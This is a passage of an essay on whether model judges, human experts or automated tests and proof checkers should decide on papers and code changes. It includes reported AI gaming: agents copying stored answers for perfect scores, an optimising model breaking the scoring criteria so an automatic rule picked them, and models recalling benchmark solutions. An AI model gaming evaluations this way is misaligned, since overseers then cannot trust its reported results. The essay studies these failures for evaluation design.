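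The correctness result is better supported, because the checkers accepted six of the seven sampled faults, but the system still missed nearly a quarter of such faults. That miss rate is tolerable in an aid that works beside two human reviewers, but much less so in a final evaluator. However, Biswas and colleagues report no human score on the same papers, and the reviewers a conference can get might miss more.

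### Advice for the author only

Organisers can also keep the model's assessment from the people who decide. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes how ICML, a machine-learning conference, did this in January 2026. Before the submission deadline, authors could send their papers to a Google tool and receive comments in about half an hour. The tool handled about 4,500 papers, and no reviewer or organiser saw its comments.

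Of the 869 authors who answered a survey, 73.3% found the comments very or mostly helpful. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. These are authors' own reports, and the tool's developers published them jointly with the conference's programme chairs.

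This arrangement suits a model that can find details but is bad at judging their importance. An author knows the paper well and can easily discard a mistaken comment, but the same comment might lead a hurried area chair to reject the paper.

### Advice to software researchers and engineers

The most detailed recommendations in software engineering concern research. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules that 22 researchers agreed on and last revised in June 2026. It reports no compelling evidence that language models can reliably judge most of the relevant properties of software artefacts. In one study it cites, Llama 2 agreed moderately with experts about the quality of simple software requirements and poorly about complex ones. Llama 2 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence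 about current ones.

The guidelines require researchers who replace people with a model to explain whether and how the replacement is justified. Researchers should also show that several models agree, for example with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works with more than two raters. Models can agree because they share biases, so researchers should also have experts check a sample.

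The guidelines say "must" for the justification, which is compulsory, but "should" for the expert check, which is a recommendation researchers may depart from for good reason. Even these cautious guidelines therefore do not reserve every judgement for experts, though they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the experts.

In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) advise engineers to treat models' outputs as support for decisions, never as final products. Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what software should do. In their experiments, models did this work and people graded it.

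GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 searched 80,642 messages between developers of the Rust programming language for those related to nine project goals and to the more concrete task descriptions under each goal. When told to reason step by step, GPT-5.5 was right in 91% of its top five suggestions for the task descriptions but only 73% for the goals. Dąbrowski and colleagues suggest that high-level aims are harder to connect with day-to-day discussion. That would support the claim that models are weak at judging purpose, but with the same prompt DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the goals (73%) than on the task descriptions (62%). Nine cases are too few to establish whether the claim is right.

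In a separate experiment, five small models wrote specifications from users' reviews of mobile apps. The specifications were clear but sometimes included requirements that no user had asked for. An engineer who knows the users could remove these, which is a good reason for review. However, Dąbrowski and colleagues did not compare engineers' decisions with the models' decisions. Their advice is based on the models' errors, and they did not measure how many of those errors engineers would catch.

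### Reviewers who know the question

Experts have the greatest advantage when they have worked on the same problem themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors, who had spent months on these questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

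They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choices of data and experiments unprincipled and the conclusions unsupported. The agents had proposed ideas close to the original authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same flaws.

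A model judge would probably have reached the right verdict here too. The agents had models review their drafts, and over dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same objections as the experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews were also far stricter than those in Verma's experiment, so model judges are not always lenient.

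The study is better evidence that deep expertise is scarce. Each review took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conferences often assign papers to people who are inexperienced or work on other topics. The case for experts is strongest for people like the original authors, who seldom make the decision.

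### Who answers for the verdict

Experts can be held accountable for their decisions, and this matters however accurate a model is. If a model approves a code change that exposes customers' data, someone has to explain the decision and put it right. Unlike a model, an expert can lose a licence or a reputation over such a mistake. A rejected author can also ask an editor to justify the decision and reconsider it.

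Who should answer for a verdict is a separate question from who judges best. A structural engineer answers for a bridge even though software did the load calculations. A company could likewise let a model approve code changes and hold its head of engineering responsible for choosing the model, testing it and limiting what it may approve.

Supporters of expert decisions can reply that responsibility at this distance covers the error rate but not the individual case. Someone whose sound work a model has rejected wants a person to look at it, and a low error rate is little comfort. A right of appeal to an expert would meet most of that need without experts deciding every case, but it would not catch unsound work that the model accepted.

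A more damaging objection is that expert sign-off can become a formality, as may have happened with the merge click at Ona and the growing number of approvals without comments in He and colleagues' study. The expert then takes the blame for a decision the model made. This is arguably worse than openly letting the model decide, because it hides that nobody has checked the work.

The same thing can happen in peer review. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools while reviewing papers. He also notes that we can't learn from the AAAI-26 pilot how much the human reviewers used AI. Some of the "human" reviews in the comparison may therefore have been partly a model's work.

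One reply is that nominal sign-off comes from bad procedure and too much work, and organisations can correct both. Reviewers could write their own assessment before they see the model's, and a team could cap the number of approvals per person. If the model's review leaves out the score, as at AAAI-26, reviewers have no verdict to copy. These measures are sensible, but whether they are enough depends on how well experts use advice in practice, and most of them take scarce expert time.

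### Losing the skill to check

Checking a model's verdict takes much the same skill as reaching one, and people probably keep that skill only by using it. Some respondents to the AAAI-26 survey feared that relying on models would weaken reviewing ability in the long term, but a pilot at one conference could not have measured such a decline.

The mechanism is still plausible. Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, as Verma notes, and many of them presumably learn to judge papers by doing it. If a model took over the routine cases, newcomers would have fewer easy ones to practise on. The loss would also be hard to notice, because reviewers who can no longer find a model's mistakes will report that it makes very few.

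The argument is weak where a program can check the result, and where experts keep their skill through other work. A developer who writes code every day doesn't need to review every change to stay competent. But a team like StrongDM's lacks this safeguard, because its rules forbid people to write or review code.

The risk of skill loss is also a reason for experts to keep judging some cases, but not a reason for them to decide every case. A journal or software team could have experts assess a random sample without seeing the model's opinion. This would keep the experts in practice, and comparing their verdicts with the model's would show how often the model is wrong. Using the model only as an aid doesn't remove the risk, because an expert who always starts from the model's list of faults gets little practice at finding them unaided.

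### The same judge for everyone

Developers usually fine-tune language models on people's preferences between answers. Verma argues that this builds in the values of the companies and the raters. The models he tested favoured benevolence, tolerance of other views and self-directed thinking. These are good qualities in an assistant, but tolerance may help explain why the models accepted so many papers. Baltes and colleagues describe a more general pressure towards uniformity. When a task has no single correct answer, a language model tends towards the most likely answer, which may not be the best. This could produce the drift towards conventional arguments that King and Worthington warn of.

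A single instruction in a prompt can affect every paper a model evaluates. The AAAI-26 system's prompt for assessing significance required the model to compare papers with published work from leading venues and to disregard preprints. The rule is defensible, but it applied to all 22,977 papers, including those in fields where important results appear first as preprints.

Disagreement between human reviewers gives unusual work some protection, although it looks like a defect in the NeurIPS experiments. Suppose a good but unconventional paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of three journals, which judge independently. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on one model that always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 30%.

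The same arithmetic helps bad papers. A paper with a faulty proof and a 30% chance of being accepted by each journal also has a 66% chance of being published somewhere. Uniformity is therefore a poor objection to a model that checks proofs, because it can be a benefit when the question is one of correctness. It is a much better objection to a model that decides which research is interesting, because judges differ in taste.

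Human experts follow fashions too, and journals could use different models or prompts, although this would help only if the models' preferences differed. Keeping the decision with experts does not remove the problem either. At ICML, the tool was not used to decide which papers the conference accepted, but about 4,500 papers went through it before any reviewer saw them, and authors had good reason to follow its suggestions when revising.

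## The case for dividing cases between model and expert

A more moderate view is that a team should divide decisions between the model and experts, choosing separately for each task and often for each case. The model decides where tests have shown it to be as good as an expert, and an expert decides the rest. For example, a model that finds errors in equations but misjudges a paper's importance could check the equations while an editor judges the importance.

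Dividing cases between a model and an expert works only if a team can tell which tasks suit the model and which cases within those tasks the model is likely to get wrong.

### When escalation is worth the cost

Suppose a model has reached a verdict on a code change. The team can accept it or pay an expert to review the change. Let p be the probability that the model's verdict is wrong, q the probability that the expert's would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong verdict and c the cost of the review. Accepting the model's verdict costs p × L on average, while escalating costs q × L + c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

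(p − q) × L > c, or equivalently p > q + c / L

If a wrong verdict loses $2,000, an expert review costs $60 and experts are wrong 2% of the time, the threshold for sending a model's verdict to an expert is a 5% chance of error (0.02 + 60/2,000). Expert review of a change costs $100 on average, including losses from the experts' own mistakes. Letting the model's verdict stand costs $80 on average if it has a 4% chance of being wrong, and $160 if the chance is 8%.

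The threshold falls as the loss grows, from 32% at $200 to 2.3% at $20,000. It never falls below the expert's error rate, because an expert who is no better than the model only adds cost.

Wrong approvals and wrong rejections usually cost different amounts, so they need separate thresholds for expert review. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the judge approved 830, of which 20 (2.4%) were defective. That is below the 5% threshold that applies when each missed defect costs $2,000. Having experts read all 830 would cost $49,800 and prevent at most $40,000 in losses. Of the 170 changes the judge flagged, however, 90 (53%) were sound. If each wrong rejection wastes $200 of the author's time, that rate is above the 32% threshold, so an expert should check the flagged changes.

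The 2.4% is only an average. Some of the 830 approvals may have a 15% chance of being wrong, and those are worth escalating if the team can find them.

The rule also assumes that a team can always buy more of its experts' time. If more cases qualify than the experts can read, they should start with those where (p − q) × L is largest.

### Which tasks suit a model

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on software in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, which appeared at the MSR software engineering conference in 2025. They took ten tasks from five earlier human-labelled datasets and gave six models the same instructions and a few worked examples. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Mixtral.

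In four tasks, raters judged short summaries of what a function does for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and similarity to a second summary. In three others, they judged whether two functions had the same goals, operations and effects. In the remaining tasks, they decided whether a variable's name suited its value, whether a software requirement described a cause and its effect, and whether a code change fixed a warning from a static analysis tool, which looks for likely bugs without running the code.

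The table shows the average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between pairs of raters for the three best models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini). The last column shows the share of cases where GPT-4 could replace one human rating without a statistically significant change in overall agreement.

| Task | Two people | Person and model | Two models | Replaceable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: accurate | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 100% |
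| Summary: complete | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Summary: concise | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Summary: similar to another | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Variable name suits value | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Cause and effect in requirements | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Functions: same goals | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Functions: same operations | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Functions: same effects | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 100% |
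| Static analysis warning fixed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 50% |

Models agreed with people about the accuracy of summaries more closely than people agreed with each other. They failed most clearly on static analysis warnings, where the two human raters agreed strongly with each other but the models hardly agreed with them. The raters' agreement suggests that there was a right answer. This task is also the most like code review, since it involves reading a change and deciding whether it solves a problem.

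Ahmed and colleagues suggest using agreement between models to decide whether a task suits them, because measuring it requires almost no human labels. Across the ten tasks, this agreement had a rank correlation of 0.65 with agreement between models and people. In their procedure, a team first has several strong models label all the cases. If the models' agreement is above 0.5, a model can replace one human rating on every case. If agreement is lower, the model should replace a rating only on the cases where it is most confident.

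The 0.5 cut-off separates the two worst tasks from the others, but Ahmed and colleagues chose it using these same ten tasks. The similarity task also passes, although models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. On conciseness, the models agreed well with each other (0.74) but not with people (0.21). People also disagreed with each other about conciseness, so there may be no stable answer, but a team that looked only at the models would not learn this. The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of sufficient agreement between models, and only the comparison of functions' goals would meet it.

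Ahmed and colleagues chose individual cases for GPT-4 using the probability it assigned to its own answer. They replaced one human rating with GPT-4's on the cases where that probability was highest, then on progressively more, until agreement among the raters changed significantly. On seven tasks, they could replace one rating in every case. Because people still provided the other ratings, this saved at most a third of the work, and only 9% on the task about variable names, which had 11 raters.

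These savings are weaker evidence for the models than they seem. One rating in 11 has little effect on overall agreement, even if it is poor. There were also only 40 variable names, so only a large change would have been statistically significant. Ahmed and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4 could replace all the raters on selected cases, and concluded that it could not do so safely. Except when comparing functions, GPT-4 had no level of confidence above which it consistently matched the majority. This result is more relevant to a final evaluator, which would replace all the raters.

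*From Brittle to Robust* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2026) extends this work to choosing software settings, where a label may have to balance several goals, such as speed and energy use. An earlier study by Senthilkumar and others found that models' labels were useful for problems with up to 11 settings but often did worse than simple baselines on larger ones. The new method collects a model's suggestions from several separate sessions, each with different examples, then uses a formula to rank them all and keeps the best. On 49 problems it found better settings than established optimisation methods, without any human labels. But the method depends on having such a formula, and a team deciding whether a patch is correct usually has none, so the result does not show that pooling several verdicts would make them more accurate.

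### Replacing one of several experts

Ahmed and colleagues let a model replace a rating unless agreement changed significantly. This puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a small sample may fail to reveal even a serious fall in agreement. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed, requires positive evidence that the model is not much worse than the people it would replace. It works as follows:

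1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 cases, and the model labels the same cases.
2. The team sets one person aside and compares that person's labels and the model's with everyone else's. It counts how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. The team tests whether the model's share is significantly above the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
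4. The team repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as one expert on 80 of 100 cases, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 88. The expert is therefore better on 20 cases and the model on 12, which puts the model 8 points behind. Before the correction, this gap is significantly smaller than the 20 points allowed, so the model wins.

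The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most. This may be sensible for labelling research data, but it is too generous for approving code, where a mistake can cost much more than the review. The cost rule suits code approval better because it includes the loss from an error.

The test also uses the majority answer of the other people as the standard. A model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score, and a model would lose points for flagging a mistake that most experts had missed.

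Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Models did worse against experts, passing on only one of the three expert-labelled datasets when the prompt contained no examples. Results also varied within the task of assessing images of skin lesions, where all the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team should therefore test a model separately on each question it wants the model to answer.

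These were models from 2024. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) applies a revised test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The test doesn't require the same people to label every case, so it would suit code review, where the reviewers change from one pull request to the next. For each case, it draws three human labels and replaces one with the model's. It repeats this over many random samples of the cases, and the model passes if the results show that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

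Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). The count rose to 95 (47%) when Omar and colleagues counted a pass with any of up to five kinds of prompt, although trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets. No model passed on the dataset where people agreed most (0.90), which is similar to what happened with the static analysis warnings.

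One of the datasets had known correct answers, so the test itself could be checked. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were here (94%). The test is less useful when people hardly agree. In simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The datasets cover subjects such as irony, sentiment and the contents of images, so the pass rates may be quite different for technical work.

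Both tests assess whether a model can replace one of several people. A code change often has only one reviewer, so replacing that person would leave no human reviewer. Calderon and colleagues offer a version for a single expert, which compares how well the model and non-experts match the expert's labels. Passing it shows that the model is a better substitute for the expert than the non-experts are, but not that it is as good as the expert. They warn that a model can pass just because the people it is compared with perform poorly.

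### Choosing the cases a model may decide

Even a model that passes such a test will get some cases wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a model's confidence to select the cases it may decide, with a statistical guarantee of how often its verdicts will agree with people's. They developed the method for choosing the better of two answers:

1. The model judges each pair several times, usually five, after seeing a different set of example preferences each time. The sets can come from different people, so each run imitates a different annotator. The model's confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer, which is low if the imitated annotators disagree.
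2. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
3. The user collects cases that people have already judged (500 in the main experiments). Starting from a very high confidence threshold, the procedure counts how often the model disagrees with people above it, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. It lowers the threshold for as long as this limit stays within 10%.
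4. On new cases, the model's verdict stands if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold.

If the strongest model isn't confident either, the procedure gives no verdict. A team could send these cases to an expert, but Jung and colleagues did not test this.

The upper limit in the third step allows for luck in the sample. If 200 labelled cases are above the threshold, the model can disagree with people on at most 14 (7%) for the team to be 90% confident that the true disagreement rate is no more than 10%. When Jung and colleagues left out this margin and used GPT-4 alone to judge summaries, they met a target of 90% agreement in 47.5% of trials. With the margin and a sequence of three models, they met it in 90.8% of trials and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. On chatbot answers, they met an 85% target in 91.0% of trials and gave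 a verdict on 63.2% of cases. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

A team needs the labelled cases to estimate the error probability in the cost rule, because a model's stated confidence is not accurate enough. On one dataset, the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people averaged about 22 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. Having the model imitate several annotators reduced the gap to 9.5 points, which is still too large when the threshold for escalation is 5%.

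Technical work needs a further change, because defects are often rare. If 90% of code changes are sound, a model that approves every change would meet a 90% target. The team should instead set a threshold for approvals alone, based on the share of approved changes that experts would have rejected. To be 90% confident that no more than 5% of approvals are wrong, the team needs at least 45 labelled approvals with no mistakes, and for 1% it needs 230.

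The guarantee also covers the average error rate over all accepted verdicts, while the cost rule applies to each case. A group of approvals with a 5% error rate may include some very safe ones and others with a 15% chance of being wrong. To follow the cost rule, the team should check the error rate among cases just above the threshold.

### Confident mistakes, new kinds of work and hard cases

A model's confidence is a poor guide to errors it makes consistently. The simulated annotators are all the same model, so if it is wrong about how a programming library works, all five may give the same wrong answer with high confidence. A stronger model might get the case right, but the case never reaches it because the first model was confident. Another model may not help anyway, since different models make some of the same mistakes.

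The labelled cases limit the damage from the model's confident mistakes. Those in the sample count against the model, and if there are too many, no threshold will meet the target and every case will go to the experts. The guarantee still holds, but the method no longer saves any work. Errors that experts share with the model are worse, because they make the labels wrong. Omar and colleagues note that every test based on human labels has this limitation.

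The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble those used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of trials. But the questions all came from the same collection of conversations, and technical work can change much more than the answers did in this test. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a threshold based on code from before the shift to AI-authored pull requests might have been quite wrong for the code that came after. Authors may also learn what gets approved automatically and adapt their work to it, for example by splitting a risky change into several small ones.

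Escalation also leaves experts with the hard cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of a set of chatbot comparisons. On the cases the models decided, an average of 90.2% of people chose the majority answer, compared with 81.5% on the cases the models left undecided. This suggests that it was reasonable to leave those cases undecided, but also that experts will make more mistakes on escalated cases than on ordinary ones. If their error rate on escalated cases is 10% instead of the usual 2%, the threshold in the cost rule rises from 5% to 13%. Escalation may still be worthwhile, since the model probably also makes many more mistakes on these cases, but a team that assumes a 2% expert error rate will overestimate the benefit.

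Sending experts a random sample of the accepted cases helps with all of these problems, but it is a slow way to detect a rise in the error rate. If experts checked 5% of the 830 approvals in the earlier example, they would read about 42 changes at a cost of roughly $2,500 and expect to find one defect. With so few defects to count, they might not notice for some time if the error rate doubled.

### How teams divide the work

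In practice, teams may divide the work without measuring confidence. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks that one of the researchers spent with a university team in 2025. The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise teaching staff, and their experts were teaching specialists, including consultants at the university's teaching centre.

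The developers first wrote their own criteria for judging the chatbot's answers but found them too generic. One estimated that a model judge using these criteria would manage about six out of ten, and perhaps nine with experts' help. To improve the criteria, the developers held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts compared the chatbot's answers with the model judge's scores and clarified the wording of the criteria where they disagreed with the judge. However, they could not rerun the judge to see whether the new wording helped. Some also found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot.

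The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. For each answer, the experts had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied and justify their ratings. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating because they thought the workshops had given them a fair idea of how the experts would judge. They also adjusted a model judge's prompt until its results were closer to the human ratings, then used it to compare their chatbot with another model. Even then, the technical lead found that adding something to the prompt could change the scores.

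The experts set the standard, and the developers and the model applied it. The team divided the work this way to save time and money, not because it had evidence that the model was as good as an expert on the cases it judged. Adjusting a prompt to match existing ratings also makes the judge look more accurate than it will be on new cases, so the team would have needed fresh expert ratings to know how far to trust it. Szymanski and colleagues studied only one team, and the quality of teaching advice is harder to judge than the correctness of a patch, but a software team with busy reviewers could easily end up with the same arrangement.

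The software companies discussed earlier mostly divide changes by the harm a mistake could do. This fits the cost rule, because the threshold for escalation rises as the possible loss falls. When a mistake would cost no more than the review, escalation is never worthwhile. Dividing changes this way also avoids relying on a model's confidence. But someone has to judge the risk first, and a change to a configuration file can look harmless and still bring down a service. If the team classes such a change as low-risk, no expert will see it unless the team also escalates cases where the model's confidence is low.

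## The case for tests and proof checkers in place of judgement

Models and experts can both be wrong about whether a patch works, but a team can often find out by running it. Some people therefore argue that neither should be the final judge of work that a program can check. A test's result doesn't depend on how persuasively the author describes the patch, and the test is easy to rerun. On this view, models and experts should decide only what no program can check.

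How far this gets a team depends on what a passing check establishes, which differs a great deal between tests and proofs.

### What a pass establishes

Suppose a developer writes a function that sorts a list of numbers. A test runs the function on one list, such as 3, 1, 2, and passes if the result is 1, 2, 3. Passing a hundred such tests shows that the function sorted those hundred lists correctly on the machine that ran the tests. If none of the lists contained a repeated number, a function that drops repeats would pass every test.

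Tests of a code change usually check whether it fixes the problem and whether it breaks anything else. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems from real open-source projects, has tests for both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others pass both before and after the fix. The model sees the problem description and the code but not the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

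A proof checker establishes much more than a test does. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. For the sorting function, the theorem might be that the output is in ascending order for every possible list, including lists that nobody thought to test. Anyone can rerun the check without trusting the person or model that wrote the proof.

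A theorem that requires only that a sorting function's output be in order is too weak. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is never out of order. The theorem also needs to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Lean will accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem, since it checks the proof against the formal statement and not against what the author meant.

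A formula copied from a paper into Lean may subtly change meaning, because in Lean 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. A proof can also rely on an extra axiom (an assumption accepted without proof) or contain "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing step. Software can list the axioms and the gaps, but someone who understands the mathematics has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

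### Taking the last word away from the judge

Checks matter most when a system keeps revising its work to get a better verdict, because it may learn to satisfy the judge without improving the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such systems in production. One model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions, and the system kept the versions that scored best. Nine of the ten sets of cases concerned contracts and legal compliance. In the tenth, a judge rated the code in 54 software directories.

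Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, some of them plain misjudgements. One package kept allocating memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its naming, while the human expert gave it 1. Another piece of code silently discarded every error, and the judge approved of this as defensive programming. In a contract case, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed the agent for overlooking a stray semicolon.

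The judge's exact agreement with the reference scores for code fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rewrites of its criteria. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi calls this the most effective change, but the gain is only five directories out of 54. Senior engineers set the reference scores for just 15 of those directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers set the other 39.

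Agents that could read files copied stored answers and got a perfect score on 47 contract cases, a failure that had little to do with the judge's opinions. Without file access, the score was 68.1%. One case had a wrong reference answer that no honest analysis would produce, so passing it revealed the cheating. Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

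The broader proposal is to use the model as an adviser instead of the final judge. Fixed rules first check each proposed change to the instructions. They limit the number of edits and examples, reject text that directs the model to read files, and confirm that the output format is unchanged. A model then assesses whether the change applies generally or only fits a particular case. It can reject a change that passed the fixed rules, but it can't approve one that failed them. Finally, the system reruns the cases and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

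In about 50 rounds, Wahi records 13 rejections or reversals by the automatic checks. In six of these, the model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence for running a change as well as reading it. Two other rejections occurred because the model proposing the changes was allowed to add up to three examples, but the check allowed only one.

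The same experience shows how fixed rules can fail. In an early version, the optimising model replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The software could then no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a score of 3 for everything. Because 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and an automatic rule chose the broken instructions as the best version. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this, yet also counts it among the 13 cases the checks stopped.

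On the contract sets with free-form answers, a model judge decides whether each case passes. The rule that undoes harmful changes is deterministic, but it compares two pass rates that the judge produced. Wahi also acknowledges that all the models came from one family, most sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. Wahi proposes no mechanical remedy for three of the failures, including the confusion of trivial faults with serious ones.

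### Judges that run the code

Agentic judges can run code or look things up before deciding, which puts them between a judge that only gives an opinion and an executable check. You et al. count a judge as agentic only if it obtains evidence, tests a specific claim, or reconsiders a verdict in light of another check. Asking several copies of a model for the same overall score doesn't qualify. The checks can follow a fixed sequence, or the judge can plan them after reading the case and revise the plan as results come in. One system they describe, MATH-VF, translates an informal proof into more formal statements, which other components then verify step by step.

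Running a patch can reveal a crash, but the model still chooses what to run and interprets the result. It may never try the input that causes the crash, or it may dismiss a real failure as a problem with the test environment. In a system like MATH-VF, the formal translation can also differ from the original argument.

A team can remove some of this dependence by requiring the judge to supply a test that exposes any fault it reports. Anyone can then run the test to see whether the fault is real. An approval is harder to check this way, because no single test can show that a patch has no faults.

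### Faulty tests

Tests can be wrong, and two audits by OpenAI show how often this happens even in carefully prepared collections. The first covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had selected from 1,699, with three people reviewing each problem to remove unfair ones. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked the faults they found.

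OpenAI published the second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. It covered SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems, and five engineers then examined each flagged problem. In a separate review, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final judgement.

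| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, engineers | SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Found faulty | 82 | 249 | 200 |
| Share of those reviewed | 59.4% | 87.1% | 69.9% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 34.1% | 27.4% |

The widely quoted 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, while OpenAI's estimate of about 30% for SWE-bench Pro applies to the whole set. The shares in the last row are probably too low, because nobody closely reviewed the remaining problems. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the problems were classified as unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes problems whose tests are too easy to pass.

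In the first audit, 35.5% of the reviewed problems had tests that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. A further 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

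Faults like these cause false rejections, which make up a larger share of all rejections as the code improves. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, so the leading model failed 19.1% of the problems, not much more than the 16.4% known to be faulty. We can't subtract the second figure from the first to find the model's real failures, because models sometimes pass faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that were almost impossible to solve fairly, and in one case its reasoning showed that it remembered a later version of the software. Still, faulty tests may have caused many of the leading model's failures. The same faults would explain only a small share of the failures of a weak model that fails most problems.

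False acceptances are harder to find. The first audit covered problems a model kept failing, so it was unlikely to detect tests that let bad code through. In the second audit, such tests were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all the problems, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. People seem to have been better at noticing what a test had left out.

The scores on SWE-bench Pro also suggest that a pass can be misleading. The best model passed 80.3% of the problems, but at most 72.6% were sound, even by the agents' lower count of faults, so at least 7.7% must have been faulty problems that the model passed anyway. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and the model may have guessed or remembered the missing details in others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks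 models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Even good tests cover only part of what a project needs from a patch. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, has twice studied what tests leave out. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its success rate was 38% when judged by the original developers' tests.

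METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, four of which had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to merge. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task. This estimate rests on only four pull requests, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

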